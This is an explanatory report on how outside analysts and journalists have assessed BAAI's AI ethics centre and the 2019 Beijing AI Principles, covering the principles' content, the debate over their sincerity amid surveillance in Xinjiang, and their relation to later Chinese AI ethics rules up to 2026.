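# Outside assessments of the BAAI ethics centre and the Beijing AI Principles

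## What are the BAAI ethics centre and the Beijing AI Principles, and who has assessed them?

The Beijing AI Principles are 15 short principles on the research, use and governance of artificial intelligence. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, released them on 25 May 2019 with the endorsement of universities, state research institutes and an industry league. Their lead drafter was Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who also led BAAI's research centre on AI ethics (here "the centre"). The principles have no legal force. Analysts and journalists outside China have disagreed about whether the drafters meant them seriously, whether the principles influenced Chinese policy, and whether they helped Chinese and foreign experts discuss the dangers of AI.

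### BAAI and its backers

BAAI opened on 14 November 2018 at a technology-transfer convention in Beijing, with China's science minister and the city's mayor present. Deng (2018), in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy*, reported that Huang, a computer scientist at Peking University, would run it under the direction of the Beijing city government and Haidian, the district where many of the capital's universities and technology companies are based.

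Accounts differ slightly on who founded BAAI. ChinAI (2019), a newsletter on Chinese AI, named the city's science commission and Haidian district as the founders and the national science ministry as a supporter. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) named the ministry and the city together as founders. The difference matters little, since in both accounts public bodies created the institute with support from universities and companies such as Baidu and Megvii. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late-2024 review of Chinese bodies that do work like that of the British and American AI safety institutes, lists the city government and the science ministry as BAAI's funders. BAAI calls itself a non-profit research institute, which is consistent with these accounts but could mislead a reader who takes "non-profit" to mean independent of the state.

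BAAI grew out of the Zhiyuan Action Plan, a Beijing AI programme in which ethics was a small part from the start (Zhiyuan is also the institute's Chinese name). According to DigiChina, the head of the city's science commission gave the plan four tasks, one of which included a "high-level joint lab to address core basic ethics questions". The others concerned open-source platforms, talent and Beijing's place as a global hub. Most of BAAI's visible work has been technical. It planned to pay 300 selected scholars about $71,000 a year each. By 2021, Beijing Daily reported, it had a team of more than 260 and had built Wudao, a model with over a trillion parameters. The South China Morning Post has described BAAI as the cradle of Chinese research on large language models.

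That technical work has since brought BAAI under US export restrictions. The US Commerce Department imposed them from 25 March 2025 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), stating that BAAI had acquired, or tried to acquire, American items "in support of China's military modernization". Suppliers now need a licence to send it goods or technology covered by US export rules, and officials will refuse applications by default. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) reports that BAAI protested, saying that its research is publicly accessible and that it takes part in international dialogues on AI safety. Its standing at home did not visibly suffer. The city's mayor addressed the opening of its annual conference ten weeks after the restrictions began, according to Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends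 and Delivers Remarks* (2025).

### The centre

Much less is on record about the centre. DigiChina called it the Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety and described it as one of two centres inside BAAI, alongside one devoted to open data. Its job was to explore principles of ethics and of safety or security (Chinese uses one word for "safety" and "security") and to work on applying them. DigiChina also credited the centre, as well as BAAI, with releasing the Beijing AI Principles.

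The centre's English name has changed. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Yi Zeng*, a profile on the Cambridge research centre's site, lists Zeng as the founding director of BAAI's Research Center for AI Ethics and Sustainable Development. The Berggruen Institute's *Yi Zeng* gives a third name, the Research Center on AI Ethics and Governance. These are most probably the same centre, since the host and director are the same in every case, but neither profile dates the change.

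The centre is easily confused with the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs and which is hosted by the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, not by BAAI. By June 2022, the state newspaper China Daily was giving that other centre as Zeng's affiliation, in Zhang's (2022) *Analyst seeks bigger role for AI in development*. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025) introduces Zeng as the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) and lists no post at BAAI. Beijing-AISI is a newer body and, according to Beijing Normal University, answers to the city's bureau of economy and information technology.

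It is therefore unclear whether the centre still operates. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* has several pages on BAAI's safety work, including its model evaluations, conferences and 2019 principles, but they do not mention the centre by name. The centre could have closed or become less active, but it could also never have been prominent, and people often drop old posts from their biographies. The evidence does support the conclusion that Zeng's institutional base has moved away from BAAI.

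### The 15 principles

The drafters presented the text as an "initiative" and divided it into seven principles on research and development, three on use and five on governance. The preamble links it to "the construction of a community of common destiny". *AI Safety in China #1*, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, identifies that phrase as an important foreign-policy slogan of President Xi Jinping.

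The part on research and development opens with "Do Good", under which AI should benefit "all mankind and the environment". The second principle, "For Humanity", contains the line that foreign readers have quoted most often: "Human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights should be sufficiently respected." This line does not specify who must respect them or what counts as sufficient. Under "Be Responsible", researchers and developers should consider the ethical, legal and social effects of their products and take "concrete actions" to reduce the risks. "Control Risks" concerns the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of AI systems. "Be Ethical" lists properties that engineers can partly build in, including fairness, transparency and auditability. Of the last two principles in this part, one favours people whom AI would otherwise neglect, and the other open platforms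 that prevent "data/platform monopolies".

The three principles on use are shorter. Users should know enough about a system to avoid misusing it. People whose interests it affects should give informed consent, and there should be ways to revoke data and services when something unexpected happens. These people should also receive education and training to help them adapt emotionally as well as technically.

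In the governance part, "Optimizing Employment" advises caution with applications that could have "huge impacts" on jobs. "Adaptation and Moderation" says that rules should keep pace with the technology without hindering its proper use. "Subdivision and Implementation" acknowledges that general principles are not enough and that particular fields will need more detailed guidelines.

The other two governance principles are the most distinctive. "Harmony and Cooperation" promotes work across disciplines, sectors and countries to avoid a "malicious AI race", based on a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis", which the text does not define. A slide in Zeng's later talk, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020), maps visions of AI between two poles, "human centric" and "ecology/cosmos centric", and includes "AI for Optimizing Symbiosis" next to "Harmonious AI". Going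 by the talk's title, the idea is that people and AI systems should live together well. The word "symbiosis" implies that AI is more than a tool for human ends.

"Long-term Planning" encourages "continuous research" on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work) and superintelligence (AI that would far exceed human abilities). It also says that "strategic designs" should be considered so that AI stays beneficial, but it sets no limit on building such systems.

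The whole document is phrased in terms of what "should" be done, with no penalties and no body to check compliance. This was typical of its time. TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019) dates Google's AI principles to June 2018 and those of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, to 22 May 2019, three days before BAAI released its own. By the end of October 2020, Zeng had counted at least 76 sets of AI principles worldwide.

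### Dates, names and mix-ups

The Beijing AI Principles were released on 25 May 2019, although many sources give the date as 28 May. These include TechNode's timeline, the introduction to New America's *Translation* of a separate Chinese text on AI governance, and the reprint of the *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) in a German data-protection journal. *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), published by the state news agency Xinhua on Sunday 26 May, dates the unveiling to "Saturday", which was the 25th. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, on the website of Zeng's other centre, also gives 25 May. Later writers probably mistook the date of a news report for the date of the release. The story was still spreading in English on 28 May, when China Daily carried *Beijing publishes AI ethical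 standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019), which also gives the release date as the 25th.

"Beijing" in the headlines of these two reports refers to a group of institutions, most of them in the city, and not to the Chinese government, as it often does in journalism. Besides BAAI, Xinhua named two universities (Peking and Tsinghua), two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league whose members include Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba. The companies therefore back the principles through their league, which is a weaker commitment than a signature from each. The central government did not issue the principles, but its science ministry had helped to create BAAI six months earlier, and the universities and the Academy are state institutions, so the principles are not a statement from civil society either.

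Three weeks later an expert committee of the science ministry issued the Governance Principles, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) made available in English on 17 June. Writers regularly credit these eight principles to BAAI. You On AI's *The Beijing AI Principles*, for example, gives the correct release date of 25 May but lists the committee's eight principles instead of BAAI's 15. The error may arise because Zeng sat on the committee and helped to produce both language versions of its text. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development* mentions this work in the same sentence as his title of director of the BAAI centre. Any assessment of "the Beijing principles" that refers to eight points, or to "agile governance", is therefore about the ministry committee's document.

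Xinhua called Zeng "BAAI director", so anyone relying on that report would take Zeng's remarks for those of the head of the institute. Huang Tiejun was the institute's dean, and Zeng led only its ethics centre.

### The assessors

Very few outsiders have assessed the centre as an organisation. DigiChina gave it a few sentences, and most other writers discuss the principles, BAAI as a whole, or Zeng himself. An opinion on one of these does not necessarily apply to the others. For example, an analyst can admire Zeng's speeches and still doubt that BAAI follows its own principles.

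Jeffrey Ding was an early commentator on the principles in ChinAI, a newsletter of translations from Chinese with commentary. When the principles came out, Ding was working on a doctorate in international relations at Oxford and held research posts at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. Readers' voluntary payments supported the newsletter and its contributors. Issue 52 dealt with the principles, and in November 2019 ChinAI ran an account of BAAI's first international conference by an anonymous contributor who had attended. The newsletter's strength is that it draws closely on Chinese sources. Ding's own comments are quick, informal reactions, not the results of a study.

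DigiChina is a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. It began at New America, a think tank in Washington, and is now at Stanford University. Its main piece on BAAI, by Thomas Lehmann, is dated January 2020 on the web, but ChinAI had already recommended it in November 2019. Lehmann was therefore assessing BAAI in its first year, when it had little record to judge.

Two policy institutes have covered the subject less directly. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, which studies China for a European audience, has written on China's model of AI development. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) wrote *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* for the technology programme of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington. The paper is about the China AI Safety and Development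 Association (CnAISDA), which China launched in February 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest had six more years of hindsight than Ding and Lehmann, but they discuss BAAI only as background.

Concordia AI is the hardest to classify. It is outside both the centre and BAAI, and describes itself as "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political groups". Yet it works in Beijing, belongs to a state standards group, and co-hosted a full-day forum on AI safety at BAAI's own conference in June 2023. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that in March 2024 Concordia joined a think tank inside China's industry ministry in collecting examples of good practice in managing the risks of the most advanced AI. It has also translated for DigiChina, so these observers are not all independent of one another. Concordia has access to meetings and people that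 analysts in Washington or Berlin rarely see. But its mission includes promoting international cooperation on AI safety, and it needs good relations with the institutions it describes, so it has reasons to present them favourably.

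## Did outside readers take the principles seriously?

Most outside readers believed the drafters meant what they wrote. They were less sure that it mattered, because the Chinese state was already using AI to watch its citizens and single out the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the north-western region of Xinjiang.

### The press in mid-2019

MIT Technology Review gave the principles a cautious welcome. The opening of its article, reposted by the website EISMD, called them "remarkably similar" to the codes of Western companies and governments and suggested that Beijing might be willing to rethink its use of AI. The magazine conceded that readers could easily dismiss the talk of privacy and freedom as disingenuous, but it saw a surprising readiness in Chinese policy circles to discuss such matters. The law firm CMS reasoned the same way in *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?*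 (2019) and called this readiness encouraging.

The principles do resemble Western codes. *From What to How* (2019), an academic review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, compared the 15 principles with European and OECD texts and treated the match as a sign of international agreement on the basics. But the match is weak evidence of sincerity. Zeng ran a project that collected AI principles from around the world, so the drafters knew the foreign models well and could have followed them either out of conviction or to win approval abroad. *China develops ethical guidelines for AI use*, a news item from the German trade fair Hannover Messe, also objected that such general rules allow quite different interpretations.

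Reactions on Twitter were more divided. Packt Hub, a site for software developers, collected several. Sherry Wong pointed out that computer vision was already being used to violate human rights in Xinjiang, and asked whether the principles were meant only for artificial general intelligence. Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology, found some parts laudable and others "rather bizarre", and drew attention to the phrase "community of common destiny". Tim Gordon was impressed, and thought Europe would have to earn the moral high ground. Packt Hub wondered whether China was sending a signal after the United States blacklisted the telecoms company Huawei, but offered no evidence of a link.

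TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, gave a more detailed assessment and thought the principles had more substance than the OECD's, which consist of five single-sentence principles and five single-sentence suggestions to governments. BAAI's text dealt separately with research, use and governance, and acknowledged the risks of superintelligence. TechNode also credited the drafters with a good track record and saw "every reason to believe they mean what they say". But it found the principles hard to take seriously given how the state actually used AI. Its examples included Skynet and Sharp Eyes, two government surveillance programmes, and a 2018 paper by state-funded researchers on models that identify a person's ethnicity.

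These two judgements are compatible, since one is about the drafters and the other is about the state. Much of the later disagreement is about how far the drafters can be separated from the state.

### Danit Gal's favourable case

The fullest defence came in 2020 from Danit Gal, then an adviser to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation and an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. In an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Gal singled out the principles for their applied approach, their long-term outlook and their use of Chinese philosophy. The essay as a whole was a reply to what Gal called the "western misconception" that China had no debate about AI ethics. Gal argued that Chinese principles largely matched those of other countries, that the discussions had unprecedented government support, and that Chinese researchers were already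 studying how to put the principles into practice.

Gal called BAAI's text applied because it suggests detailed goals and good practices for research, use and governance. TechNode had found no concrete steps for implementation in the same text, partly because it and Gal applied different standards. The text asks for auditable systems and ways to revoke data, so it is specific compared with the OECD's single sentences, but an inspector could not check a company against it. Gal found stronger oversight measures in a draft industry pledge from the same period, which called for ethical reviews and supervision by the industry itself. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a generally more critical report that MERICS published on 24 June 2021, also describes the principles as "action-oriented", but its endnote for that description cites the Nesta collection, so it is not independent support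 for Gal.

Gal considered the Beijing AI Principles unique among the world's AI principles for their long-term outlook. That is too strong, because OpenAI had published a charter about artificial general intelligence in April 2018, in Chinese as well as English. But the point has some merit, since TechNode had also noticed how far BAAI's text went beyond the OECD's on this subject.

The most original part of the essay concerns harmony. Gal reported Zeng's explanation of "Optimizing Symbiosis", which the principles leave undefined. The phrase refers to an idea of harmony in Chinese philosophy, in which all forms of life evolve together instead of competing. Zeng considered this idea especially relevant to relations between people and machines. Most AI principles put human beings at the centre and treat AI as something for them to control or benefit from. An ethics of harmony would also cover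 how people and machines shape each other. Gal thought that harmony, as applied to ethics, was unique to China, but conceded that it had "not yet moved beyond discussions".

Gal's best evidence that China acted on its ethical commitments came from privacy. Gal wrote that the authorities reviewed public services, responded to complaints, and suspended or banned services that broke the rules on personal data. Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*, examined the same rules and found them weaker than Gal did. One of the main texts was a voluntary standard, although it still forced Baidu and the payment company Alipay to overhaul their data policies. More seriously, the rules made exceptions for security, health and "significant public interests", terms loose enough for the government to collect what it wanted. Roberts and colleagues concluded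 that China was protecting people as consumers but not as citizens. If that is right, Gal's evidence shows that the government was willing to discipline companies, but does little to address most foreign critics' worry about the government's own conduct.

Writing about Chinese AI ethics in general, Roberts and colleagues concluded that efforts to define norms were still at a "fledgling stage", mostly limited to high-level principles and lacking implementation. They noted that Chinese and Western texts were similar but expected the results to differ, with China putting more weight on social responsibility and the group and less on individual rights. Gal was more hopeful, seeing more similarities than differences between countries and expecting further progress "from principles to action".

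### Jeffrey Ding's doubts about BAAI

Jeffrey Ding criticised BAAI six months after the principles were released, but the criticism was about its contribution to technical research, not the principles. In a speech, the institute's dean had said that BAAI had released Objects365, the world's largest data set for object detection. ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) pointed out that the paper introducing the data set came from Megvii, a facial-recognition company, and acknowledged BAAI as one of three funders. BAAI was also planning ten joint laboratories with companies, and Ding could not see why a company would not work with a university instead. Ding's self-described "cynical take" was that BAAI's contribution was "PR-based" and let bureaucrats believe they were doing exciting things in AI.

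Ding then limited the criticism to BAAI's "value-add to leading-edge technical research". Ding was "not saying BAAI is not doing good work" on ethics and safety, which an earlier issue had covered. This falls short of praise, but it means the public-relations remark cannot be used as criticism of the principles or the centre.

Ding expressed a more general doubt about such documents in a later interview with Germany's Konrad Adenauer foundation (KAS), during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ding named BAAI as one of the most prominent institutes in the field and said that everybody in China now seemed to have a set of AI principles. Ding said it was difficult to work out which of them "have teeth", and did not say whether BAAI's do.

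### Surveillance and the Megvii problem

The case against the principles rests mainly on how the Chinese state and Chinese companies were using AI at the time. GISWatch's *Algorithmic oppression with Chinese characteristics* (2019), a country report from the law faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, compared Chinese statements on AI ethics with the use of facial recognition against Uyghurs. It described a database of facial-recognition records and identity scans for about 2.5 million people, most of them in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, which has about 3.5 million inhabitants. The report identified apparent breaches of the fairness clauses in the draft industry pledge and in the Governance Principles. It did not test BAAI's text, which also asks for fairness and for respect for dignity and rights, but the same evidence would count against any claim that Chinese practice lived up to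 that text.

MERICS made the broader argument in 2021 and was more careful about who was responsible for what. It said that "genuine concern for AI ethics" existed in China alongside mass surveillance and ethnic profiling, and that companies, scholars and the public took part in the debate within limits set by the party-state. It warned against treating all academic research as a tool of the state and said that scholars sincerely wanted to make AI beneficial. It mentioned Zeng's centre in one sentence, which listed its subjects as AI ethics, governance and solutions for sustainable development, but did not assess the centre's work.

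In its report, MERICS listed Megvii among BAAI's founding members, along with Baidu, ByteDance, Meituan and Xiaomi, and named it as one of several companies associated with developing software for tracking minorities. Megvii had adopted its own AI principles and was one of the few Chinese companies to set up an ethics committee, but one of the committee's listed foreign members said that he had never joined. Alibaba, a member of the industry league that endorsed the Beijing AI Principles, had developed facial-recognition software that could pick out Uyghurs in images and videos.

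Ding describes a closer connection between BAAI and Megvii than a shared list of members would suggest. By November 2019, six months after the principles came out, BAAI had helped fund Megvii's Objects365 data set and set up a joint laboratory with the company. But Objects365 is a general collection for recognising objects, and neither Ding nor MERICS connected BAAI's own projects to the tracking of minorities. The evidence supports a narrower criticism, that BAAI promoted a text about dignity and rights while working with a company that had links to ethnic profiling.

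MERICS attributed such behaviour largely to incentives. The government supports AI companies through its policies and is often one of their major customers, so a company that turned down police work would risk its income and political standing. Voluntary principles could do little against these pressures. MERICS added that many companies did not seem to find working for the police troubling.

### Two readings of "harmony"

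MERICS and Gal also disagreed about the principles' philosophical language, which Gal saw as a distinctive contribution to ethics. MERICS saw a political purpose in it as well. It described harmony and the "community of common destiny", President Xi's foreign-policy slogan, as parts of a project to keep the regime stable at home and advance its interests abroad. MERICS also suggested that the phrase "human-machine harmony" in the Governance Principles, read together with the 2017 AI plan's call for stronger "public opinion guidance", might point to an intention to prepare society for more monitoring through data and AI.

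Gal relied on a drafter's explanation of the term, while MERICS looked at how the party uses such terms elsewhere. Both readings could be right, since Zeng could mean something philosophical by a word that officials liked for other reasons. MERICS itself described Zeng's work on harmony as an application of traditional Chinese philosophy.

The MERICS suggestion about monitoring is tentative and concerns the science ministry's document, not BAAI's. In the Beijing AI Principles, "harmony" heads the passage on cooperation. The MERICS foreign-policy reading fits BAAI's text better, because the preamble repeats Xi's slogan. But the slogan adds nothing to the 15 principles that follow, and a state-backed institute would have had good reason to include it anyway. It is better evidence of political loyalty or caution than of a hidden purpose.

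### The criticism in 2025 and 2026

The human rights criticism has continued, but it now mainly targets AI models and the central government's own declarations. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Wang (2026) described a "glaring problem" in the gap between what Beijing says about AI and what it does. In July 2025, for example, China joined the other BRICS countries in calling for respect for ethnic diversity and less discrimination in AI systems. Wang contrasted this with China's use of algorithms to police minorities, citing a finding by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that language models for minority languages were deepening surveillance. The institute's report, *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), treats "AI safety" in China partly as a form of political control. *The Chinese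 lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (Global Voices, 2026) introduces China as one of the countries most infamous for AI surveillance.

Wang did not mention BAAI or its principles, but the article shows that the contrast TechNode drew in 2019 still holds for the state. Wang also argued that official documents on AI do harm even when nobody follows them, because they present state sovereignty as the basis of AI governance and leave out freedom of expression and access to information. This objection applies less well to the Beijing AI Principles. They also leave out those two rights, but they call for respect for human freedom and autonomy and do not base AI governance on sovereignty.

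### Replies to the critics

Several of the critics accept the common reply that the gap between principles and practice exists everywhere. GISWatch observed the same gap in Western democracies, MERICS called it "not unique to China", and Ding described AI principles in China and elsewhere as aspirational. Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019) found in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* that Chinese initiatives, like guidelines in other countries, lacked legal force. According to CSET's *Chinese Reaction to Fall 2019 U.S. AI-Related Initiatives*, Chinese commentators in turn dismissed a set of American military AI principles as "false ethics" because the principles did not renounce lethal AI weapons.

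This answers the charge that the Beijing AI Principles were unusually empty, but not the charge about surveillance, because the consequences of a weak text depend on the institutions around it. Roberts and colleagues gave the example of European data protection law, which also has a vague public-interest exception. European courts can interpret the law and strike down legislation, while Chinese courts are subject to the legislature and, in practice, to the party. MERICS likewise thought the gap "particularly pronounced" in China, because the party regards AI as a central means of achieving its vision of government.

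Another reply is that China's leaders see no contradiction. In MERICS's account of their reasoning, if national security and stability are the highest collective goods, protecting the majority from harmful AI is consistent with using AI against a group that the party regards as a terrorist threat. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese law at Leiden University, asked in the same Nesta collection whether Chinese AI principles were a "hypocritical charade" or came from a different way of seeing the world. He looked for the answer in party ideology, which holds that society obeys objective laws and that AI can help the party understand and "engineer" it. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), a sympathetic comparison of Chinese and European guidelines, found that the Chinese ones assume citizens trust the state to protect them from commercial abuse.

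This explains the state's behaviour but does not justify it. At most, it shows that the leadership is not knowingly hypocritical. It does not help a Uyghur whom the cameras single out, and the trust it assumes is limited even among the wider public. MERICS cited a 2019 survey in which over 70 per cent of respondents worried about privacy violations from facial recognition. Roberts and colleagues accepted that outsiders should try to understand China's approach from within, but held that human rights are universal and that China's approach must still be judged by them. The explanation also gives critics a reason to expect little from the principles, since leaders who see no conflict have no reason to change course.

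The best reply to the charge of insincerity is that Zeng and the other academics who drafted the principles had no authority over the police or security policy in Xinjiang. Ding also told KAS that nobody in China could write openly about the use of AI against minorities there, so the drafters' silence is poor evidence of what they thought. This answers the charge at least for the individual drafters, and it fits the good faith that TechNode and MERICS saw in them. It works less well for BAAI as an institution. BAAI had no say over the police either, but it presumably had some over its research partners, and under its principles, researchers and developers should consider the ethical and social effects of their work.

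## Did the principles shape Chinese state policy?

The drafters had no say over the police, but they could have influenced the rules that China later wrote for AI. In June 2019, Jack Clark described the principles in *Import AI 149*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, as a "prism" through which the Chinese government would seek to regulate parts of AI. In January 2020, DigiChina called them a "potential map" for future regulation but found them "still vague".

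Both forecasts have weaknesses. Clark presented the principles as China's own, but BAAI had no power to make rules. DigiChina recognised this and suggested that BAAI could still have influence by working out with companies how to apply the principles, since it brought together academics, officials and companies. But DigiChina also wrote that "these or other principles" might serve as a guide, a forecast so broad that almost any later rule would fit it. It also did not mention the Governance Principles, which the science ministry's committee had issued seven months earlier.

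Most AI codes address similar topics, so a later Chinese rule on fairness or privacy is weak evidence that the Beijing AI Principles influenced it. Better evidence would be an official document that cites the principles, an account by someone who used them when writing state rules, or unusual wording from the principles that reappears in later texts.

### The science ministry's version

The Governance Principles followed the Beijing AI Principles by 23 days. Some of the same people worked on both, so BAAI's ideas could easily reach the committee. DigiChina lists seven committee members, including Zeng, BAAI's dean Huang Tiejun, and Yin Qi of Megvii. The chairman was Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, whom the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. The others were two Shanghai academics and Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com.

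The table compares the two texts, using DigiChina's translation of the Governance Principles.

| Subject | Beijing AI Principles | Governance Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | Respect for "privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights" | "safeguarding societal security and respecting human rights" |
| Bias | Make systems "as fair as possible" | "eliminate bias and discrimination" |
| Personal data | Informed consent; ways to revoke data and services | A separate privacy principle; ways to revoke data, but not services |
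| Monopolies | Open platforms "to avoid data/platform monopolies" | "avoid data and platform monopolies" through competition |
| Responsibility | Developers should consider and reduce risks | A mechanism to divide responsibility among developers, users and beneficiaries |
| Jobs | Caution about uses with "huge impacts" on employment | No clause on jobs |
| Other countries | Cooperate to avoid a "malicious AI race" | Cooperate with "full respect" for each country's practices; no mention of a race |
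| Advanced AI | Research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence | Research on the risks of "increasingly advanced AI" |

The overlaps on monopolies, revoking data and future risks are fairly specific, so they are harder to attribute to chance than the shared concern with fairness. The committee made the text more like a government document by removing dignity, freedom and autonomy and adding societal security. The apparently stricter wording on bias may only reflect translation, because the official English version, on the website of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), has "eliminated as much as possible".

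BAAI gave advanced AI its own principle, while the committee put the subject in the last sentence of its final principle, "agile governance", and did not name general AI or superintelligence. The sentence is otherwise close to BAAI's. Like BAAI's, its official English version begins with "continuous research" on "potential risks" and ends with the aim that AI should "always be beneficial". Zeng's work on the English version could explain some of the match, but DigiChina's separate translation has the same ideas in the same order.

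The reason for the change is unclear. A ministry may have found "increasingly advanced AI" easier to accept. The phrase is also broader, since it covers dangerous systems that fall short of human-level ability. Zeng seems to have thought the idea survived, pointing out in remarks reported by Technology Times that the Governance Principles also dealt with AI's long-term development and proposed forecasting research.

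The committee also wanted China to develop "AI security assessment and management capabilities". This goal was not in BAAI's text and probably came from elsewhere, as the 2017 AI plan had called for it in almost the same words.

The similarities do not show who borrowed from whom. According to lecture slides by Yang, the committee first met on 26 March 2019, two months before BAAI released its principles. The science minister said in May that the committee was already drafting its text. Zeng could have taken BAAI's ideas to the committee, brought the committee's ideas back to BAAI, or developed both texts together.

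Public remarks by committee members do not settle whether the Beijing AI Principles shaped state policy. In China Daily's *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (2019), Zeng said that some 40 countries and international organisations had published guidelines and that China should contribute its own experience. Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, quoted Zeng on a Chinese preference for "harmony between the human and ecology" over human-centred AI. That sounds like the philosophy behind BAAI's text, but neither report mentions that text. Slides from Zeng's 2020 talk place the committee and the Beijing AI Principles in the same school of thought, so Zeng evidently saw them as related.

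A year later Xue Lan claimed some success for the committee's work. *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says* (Dou, 2020) reported Xue as saying that more companies had issued internal policies based on the Governance Principles, but still needed to collect less user data and protect it better. Xue gave no figures and was assessing a document from Xue's own committee. Even if the claim is right, Xue was crediting the ministry's text with the effect on companies that DigiChina had expected from BAAI's.

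### From principles to binding rules

The same committee issued the Ethical Norms on 25 September 2021. Their preface, in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), says the norms implement the 2017 AI plan and the Governance Principles. The Beijing AI Principles lack this kind of official citation.

The Ethical Norms contain six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones. People must be able to refuse an AI service, withdraw from it at any time and shut the system down, and AI must remain "always under human control". BAAI had asked only for better "controllability". The right to withdraw resembles BAAI's call for ways to revoke services, which the Governance Principles had left out, but the idea is too common to show that BAAI influenced the Norms. None of the six basic requirements mentions general AI or research on future risks. CSET noted that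 the document set no penalties and did not explain how it would be enforced.

Binding rules came from a different tradition, the ethical review of scientific research. In March 2022 the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council issued a policy on science and technology ethics. The science ministry and nine other bodies followed with detailed review rules, which CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) dates to September 2023. The rules took effect that December.

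Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* explains how the 2023 rules work. Institutions doing AI research in ethically sensitive fields must set up a review committee of at least seven people. For especially risky projects, local or national authorities must also arrange an independent expert review before development begins. Three kinds of AI require this extra step:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect emotions or health
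- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger safety or health

Concordia thought the system might become an important tool for AI safety if officials enforced it strictly. The Beijing AI Principles called for implementation and more detailed guidelines, but not for ethics committees or advance approval, so the main mechanism of China's binding rules does not come from them.

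China also added AI ethics to its Cybersecurity Law when it revised the law on 28 October 2025. A new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* treats the provision mainly as a policy signal, because it creates no new obligations for developers.

### The ethics review measures of 2026

In early April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued the ethics review measures, which adapt the 2023 system to AI. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) provides a full translation. Universities, research institutes and companies that work on AI must set up ethics committees, and the requirement presumably applies to BAAI.

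The leader of a project that could pose ethical risks must apply to the committee before starting. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, tests and expected users, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five members must attend a normal review meeting, and the committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The committee generally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It must review approved projects at least once a year, and can suspend or end them if the risks change. An institution whose committee is not able to do this work adequately can use an outside service centre.

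Reviewers consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. The three high-risk categories from 2023 still require a second review by outside experts, with follow-up every six months. But developers may skip the second review if their work already goes through another approval or registration process that covers ethics, such as the one for generative AI services. Violations can lead to penalties under existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific research.

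The final text is somewhat stricter than the August 2025 draft, as translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The draft required committees only at institutions with "the necessary prerequisites". The final version drops that condition, makes privacy a separate subject of review, lists more laws under which officials can impose penalties, and bars a service centre from conducting both reviews of the same project. It looks weaker on misuse, because the draft called for applicants to assess risks from "intended use, misuse, and abuse", while Geopolitechs' translation of the final text refers only to the "expected application". If the translations are accurate, this change matters for frontier AI risk, much of which comes from deliberate misuse.

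CSET wrote that the draft required committees to confirm that AI does not endanger lives or undermine "the Communist Party-led social order". The draft uses the milder phrase "public order", but CSET's reading is plausible, since systems able to sway public opinion need a second review. Concordia AI, in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), paid more attention to how the system would operate. It considered the changes from the draft minor and expected the effect to depend on details still to come. The China Electronics Standardization Institute and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), both state-linked, were planning standards for risk assessments, committees and reviewers.

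Those details were still unsettled in May, when the industry ministry began a pilot programme. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), selected provinces would refine their review rules, help institutions set up committees, and turn what they learned into technical standards.

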